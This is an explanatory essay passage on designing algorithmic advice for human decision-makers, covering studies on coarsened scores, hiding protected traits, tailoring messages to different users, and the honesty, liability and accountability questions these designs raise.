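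Guo and Spiess also ran a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St. Paul. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home cut losses by more than half compared with always showing the same facts. It also worked better than showing all 43 facts other than the price. But the algorithm in their model has access to everything that determines the right answer, so it can pick facts that point toward that answer. A hotline's algorithm has only a prediction, and if that prediction is wrong, it could pick true facts that mislead. The simulation also used mathematical models in place of human readers.

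### Hiding a protected trait can backfire

Agencies and companies often withhold a protected trait, such as race or sex, from the algorithm so that its predictions can't depend directly on the trait. The person who decides may still see the trait and adjust for it. If that adjustment is mistaken, hiding the trait from the algorithm can widen the gap between groups.

Suppose half the families in a county belong to group A and half to group B, and the true risk is the same in both. A caseworker investigates families whose risk they judge to be above 50%, and wrongly believes that group B is more dangerous. An algorithm that ignores group membership predicts a 40% risk for two families, one from each group. The caseworker assumes this is the average of 25% for group A and 55% for group B, so they investigate the family from group B and close the report on the family from group A.

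Now suppose the algorithm does use group membership, but it makes no difference to the prediction, which is again 40% for both families. If the caseworker knows that the prediction already accounts for group membership and trusts it, they have no reason to adjust it, so they close both reports. The gap between the groups disappears even though the predictions are the same as before.

This works only if the gap comes from a mistaken belief. A caseworker who accepts the 40% but applies a lower cutoff to group B would investigate that family under either algorithm. If the trait does predict the recorded outcome, perhaps because the authorities have watched one group more closely, an algorithm that uses it could create a gap of its own. Discrimination law may also forbid an organization from using the trait, whatever the effect on the final decisions. Checking that the predictions are fair therefore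 isn't enough, and an agency that hides the trait should also compare its staff's decisions about each group with and without the algorithm.

### An algorithm that makes different mistakes

An algorithm can help the person who decides by leaving information out, even by mistake. In Song and colleagues' navigation example, an app wrongly leaves out a driver's second-best route. This helps her because she would otherwise mistake that route for the best one 10% of the time.

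The benefit is harder to get when one app serves many people. Suppose 95 drivers in 100 are like her, and the other five prefer the route that the app leaves out, but confuse it with her favorite 10% of the time. If the app shows those two routes, 90% of each group choose their best route. If it leaves out the route the five prefer, 95% of all drivers get their best route, but none of those five do.

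Song and colleagues therefore distinguish between maximizing the total benefit and making every type of user better off than they would be deciding alone. The second goal sometimes requires randomness in what the algorithm shows, but the first never does. The same conflict could arise in an office where staff make different mistakes, because a message that corrects one person's errors could cause another's.

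Tailoring the message to each decision-maker would avoid this but could be hard to defend. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate from the loan specialists' past decisions that choosing the best of the three thresholds for each specialist would raise accuracy by another 2.5 percentage points, though they had not yet tested this. An applicant with a 60% chance of repaying would then get a "Yes" from the algorithm if their file went to one specialist and a "No" if it went to another.

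### Steering people without lying to them

Coarsening isn't deception in the ordinary sense, because every message is true. Dreyfuss and Hoong told their specialists what the threshold was and how well the algorithm performed, so the gain didn't depend on keeping the design secret. It would be different to exaggerate the scores to make up for people's reluctance to rely on them, for instance by showing 90% when the true figure was 80%. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* also considers this but warns that the benefit could wear off as people learn that the numbers are wrong.

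Users may also stop trusting a tool whose messages are true if they notice its design, a risk Xu raises. If Xu's caseworker suspected a trick and treated the softened prediction of 36.8% as 30%, they would close every report in that group, and the agency would do worse than if it had revealed everything.

It also matters whose goals the design serves. The loan specialists wanted to be right, and the simpler message helped them do so more often. Xu's caseworker isn't making a mistake, but the agency withholds information to get more investigations than the caseworker thinks worthwhile. If the caseworker is right about the burden on families, the agency is using its control over what the caseworker sees to impose a worse policy. The agency would be more honest if it stated its cutoff openly and let staff, families and legislators dispute it.

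A provider might also design its messages with its own liability in mind. Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Advice, Human Review, and Shared Liability*, models a provider that shares the losses from mistakes with the person who decides. That person can spend resources to review a case more closely. The provider does best by giving coarse advice aimed at the point where the person would start or stop reviewing. One message can then cover both cases that the person would have accepted on the exact score and cases that they would have rejected. That may suit the provider and the person who decides, but not necessarily the applicant or patient.

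Withholding scores makes it harder to hold anyone accountable. An official who sees only "below 50%" can't distinguish an applicant at 49% from one at 3%, so they can't tell the applicant how close the decision was. If the rejection turns out to be wrong, the official can fairly say that the agency had a more precise figure and withheld it. An agency could limit the problem by publishing its thresholds, keeping the exact scores for audits and appeals, and letting officials see them after recording a first decision.

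It could also let people choose what to see. When Dreyfuss and Hoong offered their specialists that choice, 69 wanted the exact probability, 45 a two-way message and 35 no AI at all. Yet half of those who had been most accurate with one of the two-way messages asked for the exact probability. It is hard to tell which format suited whom from only 10 decisions under each arrangement, but some would probably have been less accurate with the format they chose.

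A well-meaning designer who knows exactly how people misread evidence still can't always correct for it. Braghieri (2026), in *Paternalistic Information Design*, shows that careful design can sometimes lead a biased person to the best decisions without losing any of the information's value. But this is hardest in the decisions where information would most help someone who reasons well. In some of those decisions, any message simple enough to prevent the mistake also leaves out something the person needed to know.
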